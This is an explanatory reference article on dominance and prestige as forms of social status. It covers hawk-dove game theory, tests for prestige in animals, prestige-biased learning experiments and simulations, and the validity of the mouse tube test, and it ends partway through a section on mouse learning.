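# Dominance hierarchies in animals and prestige in humans: two routes to social status

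## What are dominance and prestige?

Dominance and prestige are two kinds of social status. Both help people get their way more often than most, dominance through fear and prestige through admiration. An office worker who stays late and keeps quiet in meetings because the boss has sacked people for less is responding to dominance. The worker avoids the boss where possible and would stop obeying if the boss could no longer sack anyone. A young surgeon who asks to assist a celebrated colleague from another hospital is responding to prestige. The young surgeon turns up early, offers to help with the paperwork, and listens closely to the older surgeon's opinions on both surgery and wine, even though the older surgeon has no authority over the younger one and has threatened nothing.

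Status, or rank, is a position in a group that brings priority, influence or deference from others. Deference means yielding to another over resources, attention or decisions. Dominance is status that rests on fear of the harm the holder can do. Prestige is status that others grant freely because they value the holder's skill, knowledge or other benefits the holder offers. "Freely" means that the holder could not punish a refusal. People who defer may still expect something in return, as when a young surgeon defers to an older one in the hope of learning something.

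*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) introduced this form of the distinction, in which dominance rests on "force or force threat" and prestige on "freely conferred deference". It also introduced the claim that prestige is uniquely human. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) restates that prestige emerged in humans alongside dominance, an older form of status that humans share with many other species. The proposed reason is that humans learn so much from one another that it became worthwhile to defer to good teachers in return for access to them.

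Dominance has been studied for longer than prestige. The research began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who as a ten-year-old kept notebooks on which hens in a chicken yard pecked which, and who published the resulting "pecking order" in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) traces the century of work that followed and gives the definition that most biologists now use, from Carlos Drews. Two animals have a dominance relationship when they clash repeatedly, the same one consistently wins, and the other yields by default instead of escalating. On this definition, dominance is a property of a pair of animals, and an individual's rank only summarises its position in the network of such pairs. A hen at the top of one yard might therefore rank in the middle of another.

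Strength helps to set rank, as body size does in male elephant seals, but other factors also matter a great deal. Spotted hyenas and many Old World primates inherit rank from their mothers. Luck matters too, partly because of winner and loser effects, in which a win raises an animal's chance of winning its next contest and a loss lowers it.

The two routes also differ in how followers behave. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, link dominance to fear and avoidance, and prestige to admiration and approach. Consistent with this, subordinate chimpanzees pant-grunt to superiors, and people who submit may crouch or lower their bodies, as many other primates do. People who admire someone watch and imitate them, offer praise and small gifts, and try to stay close.

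A dominant individual can lose its position in a fight, but subordinates can also end or weaken its hold by ganging up, leaving, or withholding something that force cannot extract, such as cooperation in a hunt. Biologists call this last kind of power leverage. Zeng and colleagues add that language and projectile weapons would have made it much easier for early human subordinates to plot against a bully and kill him. If prestige rests on what followers value, it should fade without a revolt when the person's skill declines, a better expert appears, or people stop caring about that skill. Henrich and colleagues quote an observer of hunters in northern Canada who thought that expertise attracts a following "perhaps only temporarily".

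One person can hold both kinds of status at once. In parts of Melanesia a "Big Man" has no office to inherit and builds his influence on skill in gardening, oratory, war or magic. In Henrich and colleagues' account his core followers come to him for what he knows. People further out come for what the faction can provide, and those at the edge comply because the faction can hurt them. So the labels describe why a particular follower defers, and calling a whole person "dominant" or "prestigious" can mislead. (How much dominance still matters in human groups is itself in dispute.)

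### Why would an animal accept low rank?

It is easier to explain why an animal would want high rank than why the loser so often gives way without a fight. The standard starting point for the second question is the hawk–dove game, a model from game theory in which "hawk" and "dove" are two ways of behaving within one species. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked which mix of the two natural selection would lead to. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population follows it.

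In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Carr (2025) values the prize at 2 and losing a fight at −10. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (2 − 10)/2 = −4. Two doves share the prize or each win it half the time, so each averages 1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Let *h* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk then averages −4*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 6*h*, and a dove averages 1 − *h*. These are equal at *h* = 0.2, where both average 0.8. If the share of hawks moves away from 0.2, it tends to return. With 30% hawks, a hawk averages only 0.2 and a dove 0.7, so hawks decline. With 10% hawks, a hawk averages 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks spread. In general, the stable share is the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight, and if the prize outweighs the harm, every animal should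 fight. A stable share of 0.2 could mean that one animal in five always fights, or that every animal fights one time in five.

A population of only doves would average 1, but it could not last, because a single hawk would take 2 at every meeting. Fighting accounts for the difference between 1 and 0.8.

Animals can get the 0.2 back if they all follow the rule "the first to arrive keeps it", fighting if they came first and retreating if they came second. Each animal comes first half the time, so the average payoff is half of 2, which is 1, and nobody gets hurt. This rule is also stable. An animal that always fought would win 2 as the first arrival but expect −4 as the latecomer, for an average of −1, and one that always played dove would average 0.5. The rule works even if arriving first has nothing to do with strength. Mathematically, the opposite rule, under which the latecomer wins, is just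 as stable.

Maynard Smith and Parker cite an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, a species in which a male keeps lasting possession of one or more females. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided conflict. When Kummer later swapped the males' roles, using a different female, the male who was there first again kept her. Each male kept the female in one trial and gave way in the other, so a simple difference in strength is unlikely to explain the results.

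Later evidence has given less support to the idea that owners win purely by convention. In a well-known field test on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, a researcher netted the owner of a patch and released it after another male had moved in. The newcomer won every time. But Leimar and McNamara (2023) report in *Game theory in biology* that later observations did not support this result, since owners that left on their own and came back usually retook the patch after an aerial contest. They conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they fight better or have more to gain.

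The same game can include animals of unequal strength. Suppose the stronger of two animals wins 70% of fights, and winning is still worth 2 and losing −10. The weaker one's expected payoff is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.4 from fighting and 0 from walking away, so it should walk away. The stronger one's expected payoff from a fight is also negative, at −1.6, so it gains only because the weaker one gives way. This helps to explain why animals in a settled hierarchy rely so much on threats.

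The simple game leaves out most of what makes rank a social matter. Under the first-arrival rule, the roles keep changing, so everyone averages 1. Under a rank order, the roles are fixed, so a subordinate gets 0 at every contested meeting and its superior gets 2, although the group average is still 1. Yielding is still better for the subordinate than fighting, which would give it −4, but that doesn't make the rank order good for everyone.

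Maynard Smith and Parker excluded dominance hierarchies from their analysis because an animal in a hierarchy probably responds to its past encounters with the same opponent, and their models did not include such memory. The basic game also leaves out winner and loser effects, allies, and the option of leaving the group. Newer models add some of these features. In the model presented in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022), animals learn from rewards and penalties whom to challenge and whom to give way to.

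Yielding is also worthwhile only if the animal that yields can benefit later. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because only one can inherit the colony and a queen that yielded would gain nothing by surviving.

The hawk–dove game also has a more basic omission: it includes no reason to give way except the risk of injury in a fight. A dove would have no reason to retreat from an opponent that could not hurt it, so the game cannot explain deference based on prestige, as in the example of the young surgeon.

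### How could one recognise prestige in an animal?

Other animals can't tell us whether they admire one another, so testing the claim that prestige is uniquely human requires criteria based on observable behaviour. The four tests below are this reference's own. They follow from the definitions above, but no published source presents them as a standard list.

1. The recipient cannot compel the deference. If the recipient could bite, chase or drive off an animal that refused, fear is the simpler explanation.
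2. Skill or knowledge attracts the deference. Animals may also seek out a partner who is a good ally or who happens to be sitting on the food, and neither needs any regard for ability.
3. Followers give something up, such as food, grooming or priority. An animal that trails a better-informed companion to a fruiting tree gains a meal and pays nothing. That is knowledge-based leadership, meaning influence on a group's movements or decisions that comes from knowing more than its other members. It involves no payment to the leader.
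4. Rank, kinship, age and simple copying of success do not explain the pattern. A young animal may stay near its mother and learn from her, and an animal may copy whatever it has just seen produce food, without granting anyone status.

The last of these is probably the hardest to meet, because in real groups the possible explanations overlap. Cognition and Culture's *Learning and prestige among chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees watched two models solve a foraging problem in different ways and preferred to copy one of them. That model was older, higher-ranking and had succeeded before, so at least three factors other than prestige could explain the preference.

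Prestige-biased learning means choosing whom to copy by how much respect or attention others give that individual. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) warn that readers often confuse this bias in the learner with prestige itself. A learner could have the bias and never give its model anything in return. An animal could also, in principle, give something in exchange for access to a skilled companion without looking at what the rest of the group does.

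The tests are strict, and even a good human example does not clearly pass them all. Henrich and colleagues quote the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islanders, among whom younger men attached themselves to a man of skill and good temper. They gave him presents and helped him cut canoes, so they clearly gave something up to follow him. His opinion outweighed that of older men, so age alone does not explain his influence. But he was respected partly for his skill in warfare, so the younger men may have feared him. His reputation for a mild temper makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Kinship may also have been a motive, since the passage includes nothing about how the younger men were related to him. Animal studies will probably leave larger gaps, because researchers cannot interview the followers.

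### Which brain terms and methods matter here?

Studies of the biology of rank often involve a few brain regions. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps an animal weigh options and control its actions. The part of it near the midline is the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), and researchers call the upper portion of the mPFC in mice the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC). The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays signals to and between areas of cortex; one part, the mediodorsal thalamus, exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, helps control hormones, hunger, mating and attack. The amygdala, a cluster of cells on each side of the brain, helps an animal learn what is threatening or rewarding.

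Recordings can show that neurons become more active when an animal wins, but winning might cause the activity. To find out, experimenters switch the neurons on or off and see whether the outcome of a contest changes. In optogenetics, they use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, then control those cells within milliseconds by shining light through a thin fibre. In chemogenetics, they give the neurons an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug, whose effect usually lasts for hours. Simpler drugs can quiet a whole region, but they affect every kind of cell in it.

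## Why would people defer to someone who cannot hurt them?

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White propose an "information goods" theory, in which people who have no reason to fear a skilled person still defer in return for a chance to learn from that person.

The theory starts with copying. Lenfesty and Morgan point out in *By Reverence, Not Fear* (2019) that wood can be too scarce for a beginner to learn kayak building by much trial and error. Copying a builder wastes less of it. Some builders are better than others, so a beginner who copies the best one will do better than one who copies at random. Natural selection would therefore favour people who compare possible teachers and choose well.

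Once learners have chosen an expert, they need to get close, because it is often unclear what makes an expert good. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a quick prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits help, so she copies most of them, and she has to spend a lot of time around him to see them all.

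A hunter has little reason to put up with a beginner who wants to learn from him, and other beginners want the same place at his side. So the learners compete for it with gifts, praise and help with his projects.

Deference is visible, so a newcomer who can't judge hunting skill can still see whom other learners follow. Using this to decide whom to copy is called prestige-biased learning. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) explain why it might work better than watching the hunters directly. When prey is large and widely scattered, a hunter's catch depends partly on luck, so a few days of watching reveal little about skill. A hunter's following may reflect what many people saw over many hunts.

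Jiménez and Mesoudi also find a problem with the idea that people defer to experts in exchange for learning from them. If a crowd already surrounds an expert, each member has only a small chance of learning anything, so deferring may not be worthwhile. Someone learning to hunt, for example, might do better with the second-best hunter.

### How can fame outrun skill?

A large following may be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose two potters are equally good, and the first apprentice picks one by chance. The second apprentice joins the same potter because that workshop already has an apprentice, and the third joins because it has two. By the tenth, one potter looks far better, although nobody has compared the pots. Robin Watson, who studies this process, calls it a "snowball effect" in ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026).

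Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, simulated the snowball. They scattered 400 individuals across a surface and gave each a belief of no practical use. At every step, an individual either invented a new belief or copied someone else's. Being a popular source earned an individual prestige, *P*, which faded over time. Leaving distance aside, the chance of choosing someone to copy was proportional to

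(1 + *P*)<sup>*s*</sup>

where *s* is "prestige sensitivity". If *s* is 0, prestige makes no difference. If *s* is 1, someone with a prestige of 3 has four times the pull of someone with none, and if *s* is 2, sixteen times. Nobody in this simulation was more skilled than anyone else.

When distance didn't matter, influence stayed fairly equal at low values of *s* and became very unequal above about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, the whole population followed one individual. When individuals preferred to copy their neighbours, the change was more gradual, and those who happened to live in crowded spots tended to become more prestigious. So a steep hierarchy of influence can form without differences in skill.

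Real groups have ways to keep prestige from building on itself. Morgan and colleagues cite the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who insult the meat a hunter brings home and often share the credit with whoever made the arrow. Aché hunters in South America leave their kills outside the camp for others to find.

Fame can also spread into fields where the famous person has no special skill, because people copy habits in bundles, as the girl did with the carrots and the charcoal. Henrich and colleagues report that people in Fijian villages were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower. They were also two to three times as willing to learn from that person about fishing and medicinal plants, even after the researchers allowed for how much the villagers thought the grower knew about those subjects.

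Copying successful people outside their own field isn't necessarily a mistake. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that general traits such as intelligence or perseverance may bring success in several fields, so people may well learn something about fishing by watching a good yam grower. They see more risk in digital media, where young people may copy distant celebrities instead of nearby adults whose skills suit local life.

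Henrich and colleagues' best-known modern case is harder to classify. After the actor Angelina Jolie wrote about having a double mastectomy because of a genetic risk of breast cancer, thousands of women in five countries sought genetic screening. Jolie has no medical training, but her article contained useful information about genetic testing, and some readers may have had good reason to act on it whoever wrote it.

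When people have better information about who is skilled at a task, they can set aside respect earned in another field. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which members of existing groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, took a quiz and then chose one person to play a bonus round for the group. They tended to pick the member with the highest quiz score over the most respected one.

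### What happens when followers know little about skill?

To measure how strongly people respond to prestige, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 adults online and put them in 80 groups of ten. Participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, which made the task hard, and participants were right about 65% of the time.

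Participants worked alone for the first 10 rounds. In each of the next 40, they made a judgement and then had to choose a group member whose answer they would copy. A table showed how many times others had copied each member and how accurate that member's recent unaided judgements had been. The accuracy score covered only the latest judgement in the "poor" information condition, and the last 3, 5 or 10 judgements in the other three conditions. Each condition had 20 groups. The table had no names and its rows changed order every round, so it was hard to track any one person. Correct answers earned a bonus.

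The researchers analysed 20,035 choices by 638 people, after excluding 149 people who left early or timed out without completing the debriefing, and choices from groups that had shrunk below five. They estimated prestige sensitivity at 2.76 (95% credible interval 2.61 to 2.91). At that value, prestige alone gives a person whom others have copied twice as often as a groupmate nearly seven times as much weight in others' choices. Influence in the groups became quite unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47 on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has it all.

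How much participants relied on prestige depended on what else they knew.

| Recent judgements behind the accuracy score | Weight on prestige relative to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

People relied on prestige most when the score was based on one judgement, which was also when prestige was most weakly linked to skill. In that condition, a person one standard deviation more accurate than the group average ended up with about 8% more prestige, and the data were compatible with no link at all. Several poor performers became popular. When the score was based on ten judgements, the same advantage in accuracy brought about 50% more prestige.

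That may still have been a sensible choice, because one judgement on a task that people get right 65% of the time is very weak evidence, and prestige might have been a slightly better guide. But combining people's judgements can't supply knowledge that those people lack.

Morgan and colleagues then asked whether natural selection could produce this psychology. They simulated 2,000 individuals in groups of 20. Each individual had some ability to solve a task, mostly between 20% and 80%. Over 40 rounds, each individual chose whom to follow, using the same two kinds of information as the human participants. Those who followed more able groupmates had more offspring. The offspring inherited their parents' sensitivity to prestige, sensitivity to accuracy and the balance between the two, with small mutations.

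After 5,000 simulated generations, sensitivity to prestige had settled at around 3, close to the human estimate of 2.76. Sensitivity to accuracy reached about 20, compared with 22.35 in people. The simulation matched people less well on the relative weight of the two, because simulated individuals always gave prestige more weight than accuracy, whereas people did so only when information was poor. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to be wary of prestige because in real life it often reflects irrelevant things, which the simulation left out.

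The close match on sensitivity is good evidence that attention to prestige could have evolved because it helps people find experts, but it is not evidence about why people reward experts. In both the experiment and the simulation, followers gave up almost nothing, and the person they followed gained only a higher prestige score. Followers who give up nothing would fail the third of the four tests of prestige.

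### Can a prestigious person make others cooperate?

If followers copy an admired person's habits as a set, they may also copy how that person treats others. Henrich and colleagues built their "Big Man" model on this idea to examine whether cooperation could spread through copying alone, with no punishment, reputation or repeated dealings.

In the model, children learn whether to cooperate, and they tend to copy adults who have done well. As adults, they join randomly formed groups, each with one high-status leader. The leader acts first, then each follower copies the leader with probability *p* and otherwise does what he or she learned as a child. Each cooperator gives up *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally, including those who contributed nothing. A follower who copies a leader keeps the new habit and can pass it on.

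In a large group, the result depends on two effects of the same size:

- A cooperative leader raises the share of cooperators among the followers by *p*.
- A follower who cooperates is more likely, also by *p*, to be in a group with a cooperative leader than a follower who doesn't.

Cooperators therefore receive *bp*² more than non-cooperators on average and give up *c* more, so cooperation spreads if *bp*² is greater than *c*. If followers copy their leader half the time, *p*² is 0.25 and *b* must be more than four times *c*. If they copy 70% of the time, *b* need only be more than about twice *c*, but if they copy 20% of the time, it must be more than 25 times *c*. Cooperation spreads more easily in small groups, mainly because the leader's own contribution matters more.

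The model depends heavily on the new habit lasting. With *p* at 0.7, the tendency of cooperators to end up together is about 0.5, the level of full siblings. It falls to 0.25, the level of half-siblings, if the habit lasts only half the time and followers otherwise return to what they learned as children. If followers went along with a leader only out of politeness, fear or hope of a favour, the habit would never last, and cooperation couldn't spread in large groups at all.

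Henrich and colleagues assume that followers keep copying a leader's cooperation, even when it puts them at a disadvantage, because they can't easily separate the leader's useful habits from the rest. They also show that once cooperation is common, people who copy leaders less gain no advantage, because they learned to cooperate as children anyway. A follower who could copy everything except cooperation would benefit from the group's cooperation without contributing to it. The model rules this out by assumption, so its conclusion depends heavily on how hard such selective copying is in practice.

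In the model, prestigious people can also benefit from being generous, because a leader who cooperates gets a share of the extra cooperation that followers then provide. In large groups, genes that make people more cooperative only when they lead can spread if *bp* is greater than *c*, which is easier to meet than the condition for cooperation itself. But if the same genes also make people more generous when they are followers, the advantage disappears in large groups. On this account, prestigious leaders should show extra generosity mainly in small groups.

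Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment that gives the model some support. After a trivia contest, the experimenters gave some players gold stars, ribbons and applause, supposedly for doing well but actually at random. Each starred player then played a series of games with unstarred partners. Both players did better if both cooperated, but each could gain by defecting. When starred players moved first, they cooperated 55% of the time and their partners copied their move 45% of the time. When unstarred players moved first, the figures were 33% and 30%. Pairs earned 80% more when the starred player moved first.

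Part of this difference may have come from the starred players' behaviour. Every pair had one starred and one unstarred player, so an unstarred leader always had a starred follower. Starred players cooperated only 13% of the time when they moved second. They may have felt too important to follow, which would lower the copying rate for unstarred leaders even if a star attracted no respect.

### Do adults learn this way in practice?

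Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that support for prestige-biased learning is "mixed". In one experiment they review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other people had supposedly spent looking at each design. They favoured designs that had drawn more attention. When the researchers also showed the designs' actual scores, participants kept using attention about as much as scores, although attention was unrelated to success. This may have been habit, since attention had been their only guide to the other designs in the first two of three rounds.

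Brand and colleagues used real popularity, measured by how often participants copied each other. In their study, 269 adults started a 100-question quiz in groups and could use someone else's answer on any question. In the second part, participants who wanted help could choose which kind of information to see about the others. When earlier copying had been based on quiz scores, people chose to see who had been copied most, and almost always copied that person. They preferred to see scores when that was an option. When earlier copying had been based on random ID numbers, they showed no clear preference for seeing popularity.

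This is how people should behave if they treat prestige as a substitute for direct evidence of skill, but it doesn't require a special instinct. Anyone who knows that earlier players saw the scores can work out that the most popular player probably scored well. Average scores were 69.7% with useful prestige information and 66.9% without it, but this difference is too uncertain to show that the information helped. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied anyone.

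There is less evidence from everyday life. Prestige sometimes reflects skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters shot more accurately, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters earned respect but had no extra influence at community meetings, where education and fluent Spanish counted for more. The Tsimane may respect good hunters partly because hunting skill used to be useful.

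Whether people also learn from those they respect is a separate question. Fijian women mostly learned which foods to avoid in pregnancy from older female relatives, but almost a quarter said they had learned some of these rules from locally recognised "wise women". Jiménez and Mesoudi find little in the ethnographic record about people preferring to copy prestigious people, though this may be because earlier anthropologists were not interested in who learned from whom.

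### Are followers paying for something other than information?

People might defer to anyone who can benefit them, even if they have nothing to learn from that person. A generous hunter shares meat, a brave fighter protects the camp, and a well-connected friend can make introductions. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, define prestige broadly enough to include all these benefits. Zeng and colleagues add that traits that help someone dominate can also benefit others, and so bring prestige.

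Much of the evidence for the information theory fits this broader view just as well. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of students doing research projects in groups of four. Students who rated their own expertise as low gave more help and commitment to groupmates they saw as experts. They may have wanted to learn from the experts, or just to get them to put more work into the project. Likewise, the Andaman Islanders who joined a skilled man's turtle hunts could have wanted to learn his technique or to get a share of his catch.

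Fans are hard for the information theory to explain. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Simler on Prestige* illustrates the theory with someone who flatters a rock star in the hope of acquiring some of the star's genius. But most fans never meet the star and have no plans to write songs. A defender could reply that admiration evolved in small groups, where the most admired person was usually close enough to learn from.

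Henrich and colleagues accept that people can gain prestige by offering other benefits, but argue that these benefits can't explain the whole pattern. If followers only wanted meat or protection, they would have no reason to mimic a prestigious person unconsciously or to ask a star athlete for advice on unrelated subjects, and young children would have no reason to copy the adult whom bystanders are watching. In the Big Man model, too, followers produce little cooperation when they merely go along with a leader but can produce a lot when they learn from one.

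This is a good argument that information explains the copying, but a weaker one that it explains the gifts and help, which a follower might offer in return for any of the benefits on the list. The two views make different predictions about who gives. If people give mainly to learn, a great hunter's most generous followers should be beginners who hope to hunt, and their generosity should shrink as they catch up with him. If people give mainly for meat or protection, neighbours who will never hunt should be just as generous, for as long as he keeps providing.

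## What does a win in the mouse tube test measure?

Researchers often test which of two mice ranks higher by setting up a conflict and seeing which one gives way. In the commonly used tube test, two mice meet head-on in a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that backs out loses. Much of the evidence on the brain circuits of rank in mice comes from this test, so how we interpret that evidence depends on what a win means.

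In the original 1961 version, the mice were hungry and the winner got food. According to the review *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice*, Hailan Hu's laboratory later dropped the food because hunger made little difference to the results. The laboratory published its procedure as *Using the tube test to measure social hierarchy in mice* (2019), using a cage of four male mice from C57BL/6, a common inbred strain, as the example.

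The mice first spend about five days getting used to the procedure and learning to walk through the tube. In *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata*, a study of the brain circuits behind rank, the tube is 30 cm long and 3 cm wide, and each mouse walks through it ten times a day for three days. To test the mice, the experimenter then puts two cage-mates in at opposite ends, and they meet in the middle. If neither has left after two minutes, the experimenter repeats the trial. Each mouse meets each of its three cage-mates once a day, for a total of six contests per cage a day.

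A mouse's rank depends on how many contests it wins. In a tidy hierarchy of four mice, the mice win three, two, one and zero contests, from top to bottom. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, those three tie. One day's ranking is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because even coin tosses would produce a tidy order on three days out of eight. Under the protocol, a ranking is stable only when it has stayed the same for four days in a row, which usually takes between 4 and 14 days of testing. Coin tosses would produce the same tidy ranking four days in a row about once in 700,000 tries.

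### How does an Elo rating work?

Counting wins works well when every mouse meets every other equally often. When some pairs meet more than others, or when results change over time, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each mouse starts with the same rating, and the ratings change after every contest. Before a contest between A and B, A's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

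where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their current ratings. Suppose A has a rating of 1000 and B has 1200. The difference of 200 gives 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.16, so A's chance of winning is 1/4.16, or 24%.

After the contest, A's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected results, multiplied by a maximum step, *K*. If *K* is 20 and A wins, A gains (1 − 0.24) × 20, or about 15 points, and B loses the same amount. If A loses, as expected, A drops by only 0.24 × 20, or about 5 points. Upsets therefore change ratings more than expected results do, and a mouse gains little by repeatedly beating a much weaker one.

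### Do tube ranks match other signs of dominance?

Hu's laboratory reports that tube ranks largely agree with the results of three other tests. In the warm-spot test, mice on a cold floor compete for one warm corner. In the urine-marking test, higher-ranking males leave more scent marks. In the courtship test, higher-ranking males produce more ultrasonic calls to a female. These tests place different demands on a mouse, so their agreement suggests that tube wins reflect more than skill at pushing.

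But mice that share a cage don't always settle into stable ranks. In *Social dominance hierarchy type and rank contribute to phenotypic variation* (2019), Varholick, Pontiggia and colleagues tested Swiss mice in cages of three, once a week for three weeks. Only 42% of males and 38% of females kept the same rank throughout, though that is well above the 11% expected by chance. Of 53 cages, 10 kept the same full ranking, 16 kept the same top mouse while the other two swapped places, and 27 had no stable pattern.

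An earlier experiment by the same team used C57BL/6 mice in cages of five. Two-thirds of the males and 71% of the females changed rank at least once in three weeks. Many of these changes were probably small, since ranks in different weeks were still fairly strongly correlated (0.71 for males and 0.78 for females, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship).

Daily testing may partly explain why other laboratories find more stability. Repeated tests might strengthen the hierarchy they are supposed to measure, through winner and loser effects. Varholick and colleagues spaced their tests a week apart partly to avoid this. They also point out that the evidence linking tube ranks to other signs of dominance comes from mice with stable ranks. To their knowledge, nobody had checked whether unstable tube ranks match any other sign of dominance.

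Barabas, Lucas and colleagues (*Who's the Boss?*, 2021) compared tube results with how mice behaved in their home cages. They filmed males of two strains in cages of three or five and recorded which mice attacked and which gave way. They then measured the highest- and lowest-ranking mouse in each cage on tube scores, wounds, the size of a pair of scent glands, and urine levels of darcin, a protein that males use as a scent signal.

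A factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to vary together, put darcin and gland size in one group and tube scores and wounds in another. The first group accounted for about a third of the variation and predicted rank in the home cage, but the second did not predict rank. Mice that won in the tube tended to have slightly more wounds. The researchers suggest that an injured mouse might stay in the tube because other mice can't bite it from behind there.

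This is a serious result for the tube test, but it comes from only 36 mice, and the researchers did not wait for tube ranks to become stable. The link with wounds was also weak. Neither anxiety nor general activity in an open arena predicted tube scores, which rules out two simple explanations for tube wins.

The answer also depends on the strain. In *A Multiparadigm Approach to Characterize Dominance Behaviors*, Cum, Santiago Pérez and colleagues (2024) gave the same four tests to 32 C57BL/6 males and 32 CD1 males. CD1 is a more aggressive, genetically varied strain. CD1 males that did well in the tube tended to do badly in the other tests. Their tube ratings correlated at −0.36 with fighting and chasing in the home cage, −0.46 with urine marking and −0.36 with success in a competition for a sweet drink. Giving the tube test winner a sugar pellet didn't produce a positive correlation.

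The results were better for C57BL/6 males. Their tube ratings correlated with success in the drink competition, but not clearly with fighting or urine marking. Among pairs with a stable relationship, about 70% on average kept the same order from one test to another. So the tube test has some support in the strain that laboratories use most, but a CD1 male's win may mean something else.

### Does a mouse keep its rank in a new group?

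If rank depends only on who else is in the cage, a mouse's past rank should not predict its rank among different mice. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, tested this with 79 males of C57BL/6 background. The mice lived in groups of nine or ten for three weeks at a time, then returned to smaller cages for several weeks before the researchers randomly assigned them to new groups. In 26 of the mice, the researchers had removed the receptor for the hormone oxytocin from a brain area that processes smell, which lowered rank only in the first week. The data cover more than 4,000 mouse-days (one mouse tracked for one day).

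The mice entered the tubes on their own. Their enclosure had a nesting area with food and an open area with water, connected only by two tubes. Sometimes two mice entered the same tube from opposite ends, and one had to back out. Sensors at each end read a chip under each animal's skin and recorded which mouse backed out. The sensors also detected chases, in which one mouse pursued another through the tube.

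The researchers ranked the mice by David's score, which gives more credit for beating opponents that win often. These ranks closely matched Elo ratings and correlated with the results of an ordinary tube test run at the end.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A mouse's rank in its first and second groups | 0.57 |
| Its share of the chases started, in its first and second groups | 0.75 |
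| Its share of the times chased, in its first and second groups | 0.54 |
| Its rank and its share of the chases started, in the same group | 0.34 |

Mice clearly kept some of their standing from one group to the next. The correlation of 0.57 means that a mouse's place in its first group accounted for about a third of the variation in its place in the second. Body weight was probably part of the reason, since heavier mice lost fewer contests, although they did not win more. The researchers had also regularly mixed the smaller cages beforehand so that future groupmates would be familiar with one another. Some pairs may therefore have settled who gives way before they met in the enclosure, which could account for some of the stability.

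Chasing was more stable than rank and only loosely related to it. Two mice in each group typically started more than half of the chases. They mostly chased other high-ranking mice, which often chased them back, so the chases look more like disputes near the top than bullying of low-ranking mice. The link between rank and chasing ranged from none in some groups to 0.62 in others, and was strongest where the tube hierarchy was least clear. Reinwald and colleagues suggest that mice chase more to assert their position when rank is uncertain.

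In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer wrote that "the broader functional meaning of 'dominance' remains unclear". Tube rank was reliable but predicted little else about a mouse, so it might reflect something other than dominance. Another reviewer asked whether chasing was the better measure because it was more stable. Reinwald and colleagues replied that chasing reflects how inclined a mouse is to start an interaction, whereas rank depends on both animals and so should vary more with the other mice present. They accepted that tube rank captures only one dimension of social position.

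That is a reasonable reply to the question about stability, but stability doesn't show what a win measures, because a mouse's body length would also stay much the same from group to group.

All the mice were male. The researchers mention similar preliminary results in females, but have not published them. Cum and colleagues note that research on mouse hierarchies mostly uses males, partly because C57BL/6 females rarely fight and their most visible hostile behaviour is barbering, or plucking out a cage-mate's fur. Many studies also drop groups that never form a stable hierarchy, which makes mouse society look more orderly than it is.

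### Do better learners rank higher?

The mice also did a learning task in the same enclosure. To get water, a mouse put its head into a port and smelled one of two odours. Licking earned a drop of water if the odour was the rewarded one and a six-second wait if it wasn't. The rewarded odour switched every three days, so the mice had to keep relearning which one signalled water. Each mouse did an average of 463 trials a day.

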